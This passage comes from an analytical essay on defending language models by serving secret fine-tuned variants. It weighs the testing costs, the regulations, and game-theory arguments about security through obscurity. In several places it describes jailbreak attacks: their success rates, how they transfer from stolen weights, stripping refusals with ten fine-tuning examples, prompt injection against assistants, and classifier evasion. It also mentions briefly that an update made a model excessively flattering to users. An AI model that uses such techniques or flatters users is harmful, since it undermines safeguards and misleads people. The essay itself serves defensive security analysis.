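The developer also has to judge the answers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), a test of commercial models by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, compared its automated judge with human labels on 600 answers. The judge missed 23.6% of the successful attacks. At that miss rate, a developer needs about 3,900 trials instead of 3,000 to establish a bound of 0.1%. The judge also wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that weren't successful attacks. At that rate, 600,000 trials on perfectly safe variants would produce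 13,800 false alarms for people to read. The true number would probably be lower, because part of the sample contained equal numbers of flagged and unflagged answers, which tends to inflate the rate.

### Testing a sample of the variants

If the developer draws variants at random from a defined family, such as base weights plus noise of a stated size, it can test some of them to learn about the rest. If k randomly chosen variants all pass, the share of bad variants in the family is probably below 3/k.

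| Plan | Trials | What a clean result establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 trials on each of 200 variants | 600,000 | Each variant's failure rate is below 0.1% | A few variants slightly worse than that |
| 3,000 trials on each of 60 variants | 180,000 | No more than about 5% of variants are worse than 0.1% | Up to ten bad variants out of 200 |
| 15 trials on each of 200 variants | 3,000 | The average failure rate across variants is below 0.1% | One very bad variant |

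The last plan requires no more testing than a single model does, but it protects individual customers poorly, because the average across variants can be good even when one customer's variant is not. A variant that gives a harmful answer one time in ten would pass all 15 of its trials 21% of the time.

Testing 60 of the 200 variants is a reasonable compromise, but if only one is bad, the sample has a 70% chance of missing it. An attacker can also look for the bad ones. If 5% of variants are unusually weak and each new account gets a different variant, an attacker who opens 20 accounts has a 64% chance of getting at least one weak variant.

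Timm and colleagues faced a similar problem with 1,500 jailbreak prompts. Running all of them on 360 harmful requests and four models would have taken about 2.2 million answers. They first tried each prompt on 40 requests per model, which took 240,000 answers, and carried forward only the prompts that did well. A developer could screen variants in the same way, with a few trials on each and many more on any that look suspicious. This finds large defects with few trials, but a variant that fails on one request in a thousand has a 96% chance of getting through 40 trials without a failure.

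Sampling works less well for hidden fine-tuning, because somebody chooses the data and settings by hand. Sixty clean variants are weak evidence about the next one if the developer fine-tunes it on different data. These calculations also don't cover requests unlike those in the test, and attackers look for such requests.

### Rules on modified models

Developers' policies leave them some room to assess variants as a group. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic says that one analysis might cover a broad category of models, so that each release doesn't need a new one. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), every covered model goes through automated tests before deployment and can be assessed further at any point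 afterwards. OpenAI introduced the automated tests in an earlier policy, partly to keep up with frequent model updates, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

Companies that sign the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) accept more detailed duties for their most capable models. Versions that differ in fine-tuning or safeguards can count as versions of one model. The risk assessment must consider all the versions that together create the risk, including those in wide use. If a change, such as further training, materially undermines the company's case that the risks are acceptable, the company must update its report to the EU's AI Office. If it made the change deliberately, it must finish a full new assessment before releasing the changed model.

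The Code requires a less extensive assessment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. The new model must score no higher, within a negligible margin, on relevant quick benchmarks, and the company must not know of any difference that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. A secret variant could qualify, but evidence that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals makes it harder to claim, without testing, that no such difference exists. If the model the variants were compared with lost its status as a safe reference, the company would have six months to find another or assess every variant in full.

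Qualifying is especially important for a developer who replaces variants on a schedule, because the Code otherwise normally requires evaluation by both the company and independent outsiders. It considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, so a variant replaced every month would be due for replacement at about the time its evaluation finished.

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its most demanding requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to National Law Review. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill says that a developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A few megabytes of low-rank corrections would presumably not count as a substantial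 modification, but a new round of safety training might. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and large developers must regularly send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025).

### Keeping a secret from attackers but not from auditors

A developer can meet these duties without giving up the secret, because it can separate the method from the key, as Kerckhoffs recommended. An auditor needs to know how the developer makes variants and how they behave, but not the particular noise or key behind the variant a customer is using.

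The European Code already distinguishes between these audiences. The AI Office gets the company's report without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires. The public gets a summary at most, and the company may remove anything that would make its safeguards less effective. Outside evaluators must have information-security procedures and agree to protect commercial secrets. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with some redactions, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that an independent third party reviews any report on a "highly capable" model that Anthropic considers significantly redacted. Timm and colleagues similarly published their results without the working prompts and offered the full version to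 governments, developers and established security researchers on request.

A developer with a defined family of variants can draw fresh ones for the auditor to test, then discard them. The auditor learns how the family behaves, and a leak from the auditor would not expose the variants in use. If the developer instead needs to show that a tested variant is the one in service, it can give the auditor a cryptographic hash of that variant's weights, a short fingerprint that would change if any weight changed.

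Sharing the weights themselves with an auditor adds some risk. In the earlier example of a thief who has the base model and may also have the variant, an additional, independent 5% chance that the variant leaks from the auditor would raise his success rate from 44% to about 47%. This increase is small compared with the benefit of an independent check, but it grows with the number of auditors.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card, the document describing a model's tests and risks, covers both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic discloses that the two products have the same weights but different safeguards. Tests of what the weights can do therefore apply to both products, and only the tests of safeguards need repeating. Secret variants have different weights, so the developer has to show that results from one apply to another.

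### What customers lose

Fine-tuning can reduce a model's general ability as well as its safety, and even the image classifiers that worked well as separate copies lost a point or two of accuracy. Customers also lose some consistency. A bank that has checked a model's answers on its own documents has to repeat those checks if the developer replaces the variant, and two branches with different variants may get different answers to the same question. Noise that changes with every request is worse, because nobody can reproduce an answer to investigate a complaint.

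Cai and colleagues found that exact repetition is already rare. But customers object when behaviour changes noticeably. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because users complained that the model had become excessively flattering, even though the company's standard tests before release had looked good. A developer that keeps its changes secret is in a more awkward position, because it can't tell customers exactly what changed. Its support staff would also need each customer's variant to reproduce a fault, so more people would have access to the secret.

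Serving one shared variant costs no more than serving the base model. Separate variants are much more expensive if each is a complete copy. For a 7-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per weight, 200 copies take up 2.8 terabytes, and 200 copies of a leading model would need hundreds of terabytes. The larger cost is idle hardware. If a group of processors can handle 64 requests at once but a customer sends only four at a time on average, a dedicated copy costs 16 times as much per request as a fully used shared one.

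Low-rank variants avoid most of this. Corrections of 8 megabytes each would take 1.6 gigabytes for 200 customers, and a server can apply different corrections to requests in the same batch with some extra computation. But ordinary low-rank fine-tuning gives little protection, so the developer would need a defensive version like that of Wertheizer and colleagues.

### When the defence pays for itself

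Attack cost includes computation, queries, time and the risk of discovery, all of which can be expressed roughly in money. Let C₀ be the cost of a successful attack when the service runs the base model, C₁ the cost when it runs a secret variant, and Cₐ the cost of the cheapest other way to get the same result. A sensible attacker takes the cheaper option, so

added attack cost = min(C₁, Cₐ) − C₀

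If Cₐ is already below C₀, the added cost is zero, because the attacker had no reason to use the stolen weights in the first place. The defence is worth having if

added attack cost × attacks deterred per dollar × loss per attack > testing cost + quality cost + serving cost

The table uses transfer rates from Tan and colleagues for the first two defences and an invented rate for the third. The cost of each attempt, $50 for preparing an input and risking an account, is also an assumption. C₀ is therefore $50, and C₁ is $50 divided by the transfer rate. The costs of the other routes, $278 and $58, are Timm and colleagues' estimates for finding jailbreaks without any weights.

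| Defence | Transfer rate | Cost per success | Added cost, no other route | Added cost, other route at $278 | Added cost, other route at $58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80% | $62.50 | $12.50 | $12.50 | $8 |
| Keyed fine-tuning | 28% | $179 | $129 | $129 | $8 |
| Hypothetical strong variant | 1% | $5,000 | $4,950 | $228 | $8 |

With another route at $58, the strongest defence in the table is worth no more than the weakest.

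Suppose each extra dollar of attack cost deters one attack a year and the average loss per attack is $2,000. Keyed fine-tuning is then worth about $258,000 a year if the other route costs $278, but only $16,000 if it costs $58. Testing one variant costs about $500, from 3,000 test answers at 5 cents each and 69 false alarms that take $5 each to review. Testing 200 variants costs $99,000, or nearly $1.2 million a year if the developer replaces them all monthly. A change that reduced the developer's $50 million revenue by 0.1% would add another $50,000.

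These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how many attacks an extra dollar of cost deters. Judging by them, a single shared variant is cheap to test, so its value depends mostly on whether customers notice a loss of quality. Frequently replaced, individual variants are much harder to justify.

### The attacker's other routes

Timm and colleagues measured the cost of one of those other routes. In June and July 2026, they tested leading commercial models through the same public interfaces that any customer can use. They collected 67 known jailbreaking techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. They called a combination universal if it produced usable harmful answers to at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive,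 and cyber threats.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The prices assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's own tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a particular criminal would pay. They also cover a prompt that works on most requests in an area, whereas the $50 attempt in the earlier example buys an input for a single request. The other route therefore looks even cheaper than the table suggests.

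A new release can have a different pattern of weaknesses. The expert's combinations produced ten universal biological jailbreaks against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas they produced a similar number or more against the newer model. Someone who tested only the biological requests would have thought the update a clear improvement.

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, finding no successes among 1,000 random combinations means, by the 3/n rule, that the share of working combinations is probably below 0.3%. Up to 300,000 of the 100 million combinations could still work. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, because these cost more to run. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, got past deployed safety classifiers almost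 every time with almost no loss in answer quality.

A jailbreak would be a poor substitute if it made the model much less capable, and earlier research had found that complicated jailbreaks do. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models and found that the loss shrinks as models improve. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. Developers therefore shouldn't count on degraded answers to make jailbreaking less attractive.

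The cheapest attack depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants harmful information can use whichever company's model is easiest to break, so the relevant price may be $58 even if the developer's own model is much harder to jailbreak. A thief who has the base weights may not need any company's service. If his hardware can run the model, he can fine-tune away the refusals in his own copy, so a secret variant adds almost nothing to his costs. Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples for this fine-tuning.

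An attacker who wants to hijack somebody else's AI assistant can't switch to another company's model, because his injected instruction has to work on the model his victim uses. If the developer serves one variant to everyone, he can open an account and adjust his text until it works, which may take less work than preparing it on the stolen base model. Individual variants make this method less useful, so they could hinder this kind of attack the most, provided that weaknesses in one variant rarely appear in the others.

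## Whether the defender gains by keeping the defence secret

A developer who decides to use a secret variant must also decide what to tell the public about it. The developer can publish the method for making variants and hide only the one in service, as Kerckhoffs would have advised, or hide both. Two recent papers use game theory to study this kind of secrecy, and they seem to reach opposite conclusions.

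### Hiding which model is running

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, model an attacker who prepares altered images on his own classifier and sends them to the defender's, which he can't query. Each player chooses either an ordinary classifier or a defended one, strengthened against altered images. The attacker's payoff is the share of images that the defender's classifier gets wrong, and the defender's payoff is the share it gets right, so whatever one player gains the other loses.

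Fenaux and colleagues measured the payoffs by running nine published attacks on 181 classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table, from the shorter conference version of their paper, gives the average increase in errors in percentage points.

| Attacker prepares on | Defender runs | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | Ordinary model | 71.4 | 33.3 |
| Defended model | Ordinary model | 19.3 | 7.1 |
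| Ordinary model | Defended model | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Defended model | Defended model | 8.1 | 4.0 |

The attacker does better when he and the defender both choose defended models or both choose undefended ones, even if two defended models use different defences. He therefore wants to know whether the defender's model is defended.

One of the attacks, VNI-FGSM, shows how the game works on ImageNet. The figures are total error rates, which include the classifier's mistakes on unaltered images.

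| | Defender runs ordinary model | Defender runs defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker prepares on ordinary model | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Attacker prepares on defended model | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender always runs the defended model, the attacker prepares on a defended model and causes 36.41% errors. The defender can do slightly better by sometimes running the ordinary model. Let q be the share of the time it does so. The attacker's two options are equally good when

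58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

which gives q = 21.5% and an error rate of 36.07% whichever option he picks. This is the defender's part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only his own. Fenaux and colleagues compare it with a game in which the defender chooses one model and the attacker sees the choice before he moves. The defender then always runs the defended model, so transparency costs it 0.34 points.

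Across the nine attacks and two sets of images, the defender lost between 0.02 and 1.04 points through transparency in 11 of 18 cases and nothing in the other seven. A real attacker would also choose the best of the nine attacks. Against an attacker who could do so, the defender lost 0.18 points through transparency on ImageNet and nothing on CIFAR-10.

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that a defender can benefit from concealing even the fact that a model is defended. Their figures support this, but the gain from secrecy is tiny compared with the gain from the defence itself. On ImageNet, the best attack causes a 71.1% error rate on ordinary models. Openly running a defended model cuts this to 36.4%, and keeping the defence secret cuts it to 36.2%.

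The result also depends on the assumption that an open defender must commit to a single model and can't announce a random mixture. If it could, it would lose nothing by being open, because one side's gain in this game is the other's loss, and the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, implies that a player in such a game can safely announce its best mixture. The defender could publish that it uses the ordinary model 21.5% of the time and the defended model 78.5%, and still hold errors to 36.07%, as long as it hid which model it drew each time. If it revealed the draws too, errors would rise to about 41%. The game therefore gives a stronger reason to hide the draws than to hide the method.

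The same reasoning applies to a developer with n variants, all of which have leaked. Suppose an input works with probability a on the variant the attacker prepared it for, and with probability b on any other. If the developer picks a variant at random and hides which one it is running, the attacker succeeds with probability

b + (a − b) ÷ n

With a at 100%, b at 28% and 50 variants, the attacker succeeds 29% of the time, compared with every time if he knew which variant was running. Secrecy helps far more here than in the image experiments, because attacks transfer poorly between variants. The 28% is a stand-in for the transfer rate between variants, taken from the rate at which attacks on a base model worked on Tan and colleagues' keyed variants. An attacker who prepared one input on several variants together would probably do better. With b at 80%, as for ordinary fine-tuning, an attacker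 who doesn't know which variant is running still succeeds 80% of the time.

Fenaux and colleagues also assume that the attacker gets one try and can't query the defender's model, since a service can limit queries. These assumptions fit an attack using an altered road sign better than an attack on a public chatbot.

### Hiding the design from outsiders

Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, study the opposite worry, that hiding a system keeps honest researchers away while criminals go on looking. The players are hackers, who are either good or bad. Good hackers report the flaws they find so that the owner can fix them, and bad hackers exploit or sell them. Each hacker chooses whether to examine an open system at no cost, a closed system at a cost k, or neither. The first to find a flaw gets a reward V, and more skilled hackers are more likely to be first.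 A hacker's expected payoff is therefore

V × (chance of finding a flaw first) − cost of examining the system

He prefers the closed system when

V × (p_closed − p_open) > k

where p_closed and p_open are his chances of being first on each system. Suppose fewer hackers look at the closed system, so his chance there is 50% compared with 20% on the open one, and let k be 1. A bad hacker with a reward of 10 gains 3 by choosing the closed system, which is more than the cost. A good hacker with a reward of 2 gains only 0.6, so he stays with the open one. Good and bad hackers are equally skilled in the model, but only those who expect a large reward find the closed system worth the trouble.

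Park and Park prove that when a flaw in a closed system is found, the finder is more likely to be a bad hacker than if the system were open. With only two hackers, this requires the bad hacker's reward to be at least twice the cost of examining the system. In the larger models, the number of hackers is random, rewards vary from person to person and there may be many systems. With enough hackers in these models, a bad hacker is also more likely to be the first to find the flaw in a closed system than in an open one, even counting the cases where nobody finds it.

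The result can hold with only a few hackers. Park and Park assume that one hacker in five is bad and estimate how many hackers the result requires on average. When bad hackers expected an average reward of 2 and good ones 1.5 or less, between 6 and 63 were enough, depending on the cost of examination and how much skill mattered. When good hackers expected 1.9, almost as much as bad ones, the requirement rose to 4,303 in the worst case. These are cautious upper limits, and the true numbers are probably lower.

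The argument depends mainly on the assumed difference in rewards. Park and Park base this assumption on interviews with security researchers, who described the price of an important flaw as "life-changing money" and reported flaws mostly out of a sense of public duty. The result also requires that at least some good hackers can examine open systems for free. If everyone faces even a small cost, the proof no longer holds for very large numbers of hackers, though Park and Park expect the result to hold at realistic numbers.

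The theorem's model stops when somebody finds the flaw. A good hacker's discovery helps only if the developer can then repair the flaw, and a developer can't patch a jailbreak as it would patch a line of code. When Yang and colleagues tried to repair a model against attacks they had discovered, half of the attacks still worked. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, mention a suggestion that, for this reason, AI may resemble biosecurity more than computer security. If repairs are only partly effective, openness is worth less than the theorem implies.

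Theft of a model also puts honest researchers at a disadvantage, because the thief can study the base weights at leisure while they won't use stolen weights. The developer can narrow this gap without publishing any weights by documenting the system, promising not to sue researchers or paying for reports, all of which Park and Park count as making a system more open.

The two papers answer different questions. In the image game, only the attacker examines the model, and the secret is which model is running. In the hacker game, the secret is how the system works, and the owner has no variants to choose between. A developer can let outsiders study its method, as Park and Park would recommend, and still conceal which variant it serves, as Fenaux and colleagues would. The papers conflict only over how much else to hide, including whether a defence exists.

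### Attackers with limited skill

Kerckhoffs and Shannon told the defender to assume that the enemy knows the system. In *Gaming security by obscurity*, Pavlovic (2011) thinks modern cryptographers go further and assume that the attacker will find any attack that exists. They accept that the attacker has limited computing power but treat him as an "omnipotent programmer". Pavlovic asks whether a defender could also benefit from the limits on the attacker's skill.

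He illustrates the value of information with a game between an attacker and a defender who hold territories with borders of equal length. At each step, both decide how to spread equal forces along their borders, and the border moves wherever one side pushes harder. The attacker wins if he makes the defender's territory too small to hold an asset, and the defender wins if he prevents this. Each can see the other's next move only inside the region that his own territory surrounds.

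A defender who forms a tight circle has the shortest border to defend, but an attacker who surrounds him can see and attack every weak point. If the defender instead gives up some territory, he can draw the attacker into a region he can observe. Pavlovic argues that this defender wins in the long run if he starts with enough territory and the attacker keeps being drawn in. The second condition is a strong assumption, and Pavlovic acknowledges that real attackers are less cooperative.

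For a developer, the equivalent is to watch the failed attacks that a secret variant causes and learn from them.

Pavlovic's other idea is that an attack can be easy to run but hard to invent. He measures this by a "logical distance":

D(S, A) = running time of the shortest program that turns a description of system S into attack A

A system would be secure in this sense if D were large for every attack on it. Pavlovic's example is an imaginary cipher that nobody could break without also proving P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have answers that are quick to check but slow to find. Most computer scientists believe the conjecture, so a fast attack on the cipher may well exist, but finding it would be nearly as hard as proving the conjecture. The proof carries a $1 million prize, so he suggests the cipher could safely protect a bank account holding that much.

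Pavlovic assumes in this example that the attacker can read the system's code but lacks the idea for the attack, so the example doesn't rely on a hidden design. Elsewhere in the paper he claims that a defender can gain by hiding its methods, but he presents this as a proposal that others would have to confirm.

The idea fits language models poorly because an attacker with the weights doesn't need much inspiration. Programs such as GCG use the weights to generate working attacks automatically. Skill still makes some difference. GCG attacks prepared on a base model worked on fine-tuned versions 46% of the time, compared with 80% for an attack designed for this purpose. Developers were better protected until Tan and colleagues published that attack. Pavlovic explains that DVD copy protection also worked only until people learned where to find the key, because every disc had to carry it.

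The gap in skill is probably shrinking as well. Park and Park note that AI tools now let many more people find vulnerabilities. In an early example, Carlini attacked AI-Guardian with help from a language model.

### When disclosure helps attackers more than defenders

Peter Swire, an American law professor, tried to explain why soldiers and programmers disagree about secrecy. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, a mailing-list message announcing his article *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) contrasted the slogan that there is no security through obscurity with the wartime warning that "loose lips sink ships". The article sorts disclosures into four cases by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders.

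| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers a lot | Military secrets: hide them | Information sharing: tell selected people |
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: disclosure hardly matters | Open source: publish |

Swire explains the disagreement by arguing that secrecy works best against a first attack. A hidden trap on a battlefield may catch the first soldiers who cross it, but computer attackers can often try again with little effort and learn from each failure. His earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), lists firewalls, packaged software and encryption as areas where obscurity is weak. With packaged software, for example, anyone can buy a copy and attack it repeatedly at home.

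By this reasoning, secrecy should protect a chatbot less than it protects a victim who receives a single injected instruction by e-mail, unless the attacker can practise on an account with the same variant.

Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, objected to the comparison with physical security. He asked whether Swire knew if anyone had hacked him that day, and if anyone had stolen his chair. People notice when a chair is missing but may not notice when someone has copied their data, such as a model's weights.

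Two others thought Swire had oversimplified the case for disclosure. Barry Fitzgerald (2004), replying on the mailing list, agreed that secrecy and disclosure both have a place but said that Swire had misrepresented the people who argue for disclosure. Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, pointed out that these people don't ask anyone to disclose everything.

### Publishing the method or hiding it too

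Swire's questions have different answers for a secret variant's key or weights than for its method. Publishing the key or weights would help attackers a great deal and outside researchers only somewhat, so the developer should share them only with auditors, if anyone. Publishing the method helps researchers look for flaws, but how much it helps attackers depends on the method.

A rough calculation can show when publication pays. Suppose that publishing the method raises the attackers' success rate by g points. Suppose also that it raises by f the chance that an honest researcher finds a serious flaw before the attackers do, and that repairing the flaw cuts their success rate by r points. Publication is worthwhile if

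f × r > g

Yang and colleagues' repair cut the success rate of their attack by 50 points, so r is 50 in the table. The values of g come from three different experiments.

| What attackers learn | Rise in their success rate (g) | Extra chance of an honest discovery needed (f) |
|---|---|---|
| That an image classifier is defended (largest cost in Fenaux and colleagues) | 1 point | 2% |
| How the developer makes keyed variants (Tan and colleagues) | 5 points | 10% |
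| That the target is a fine-tuned relative, for an attacker who would otherwise use GCG | 34 points | 68% |

The last column gives only rough magnitudes, because the second row relies on Tan and colleagues' test with ten random keys and the repair experiment was small. A cleverer attacker might do better than the one in Tan and colleagues' test.

The last row is the best case for hiding both the method and the variant, but it assumes the attacker wouldn't guess that the developer had fine-tuned the model. Fine-tuning is so common that an attacker whose inputs failed would probably suspect it, and he could check with a test like Gao and colleagues'. Hiding the method would then mostly delay people who use ready-made attacks.

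For keyed fine-tuning, publishing the method and hiding the key looks like the better policy. If nobody outside the designers' team has tested the defence, publishing the method could plausibly raise the chance that an honest researcher finds a flaw by 10%. For ordinary fine-tuning, whether to publish hardly matters, because the variant gives little protection against a capable attacker either way.

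A developer who hides both may also misjudge its defence, as most of the designers whose defences Athalye and colleagues tested had done. It would then learn of the weakness from an attacker or from testing it arranges.

### Obscurity as an extra layer

Few practitioners would rely on obscurity alone, but they disagree about whether it is useful on top of other defences. Spafford and the MITRE catalogue, for example, treat it as an acceptable additional layer. Hall and colleagues grant that it can help, since an attacker who doesn't know how a well-built system works must first find out. They object that owners come to rely on secrecy, and that secrecy weakens systems over time by shielding them from criticism.

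Schneier (2004), in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, argues that secrecy usually adds only a false sense of security. His example is the US Department of Homeland Security, which wanted regulators to keep reports of network failures secret in case terrorists used them as a map. In a passage that Park and Park quote, he recalls that before researchers routinely published software bugs, companies denied that the bugs existed and didn't bother to fix them. Bellovin and Bush also thought that hiding a flaw makes it less likely to be fixed.

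The disagreement is partly about whether developers stay careful when outsiders cannot check what they do. If a developer tests its model as thoroughly as it would without the secret, hiding the variant can only add to an attacker's work. If it tests less because of the secret, it replaces a stronger protection with a weaker one. A developer can check for this by running its safety tests with attackers who have the variant's weights. If the results would be unacceptable after a leak, the developer is relying mainly on the secret.

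Hall and colleagues cite Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and its developers fix bugs promptly. Similarly, if a defender published a method for making variants and no researcher found it interesting, the method would get little scrutiny, while attackers would have a reason to read it.

### What the laboratories publish

Leading AI companies are more open about their safeguards than about their training. Fenaux and colleagues say Anthropic and OpenAI have championed openness about defences. In 2025, Anthropic published the design of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and invited the public to attack a demonstration. Four participants got through all its levels. That year, OpenAI published experiments in which giving a model more time to reason often made attacks less successful.

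By 2026, the companies regularly included such disclosure in their reporting, within limits, as in Anthropic's system cards and partly redacted Risk Reports. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes the weights of the filters on its main services. Publishing them would let an attacker practise attacks on the filters offline. Meta did publish the weights of its defended version of Llama 3.1.

Companies are much more guarded about how they make the models themselves. Hall and colleagues observe that they have generally preferred to hide how they collect data, train and fine-tune. A company may keep a secret to protect its systems or to stay ahead of its rivals, two motives that Swire separated in a later article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (2006). Hidden fine-tuning serves both purposes, so a company's silence about it is weak evidence that the company considers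 it a useful defence.

No leading developer seems to have announced that it serves a secret variant of its model to stop attacks prepared on stolen weights. One could be doing so without outsiders knowing, since companies often change their models without explanation. Announcing the practice would give attackers little they couldn't guess, and it would let researchers test whether it works.
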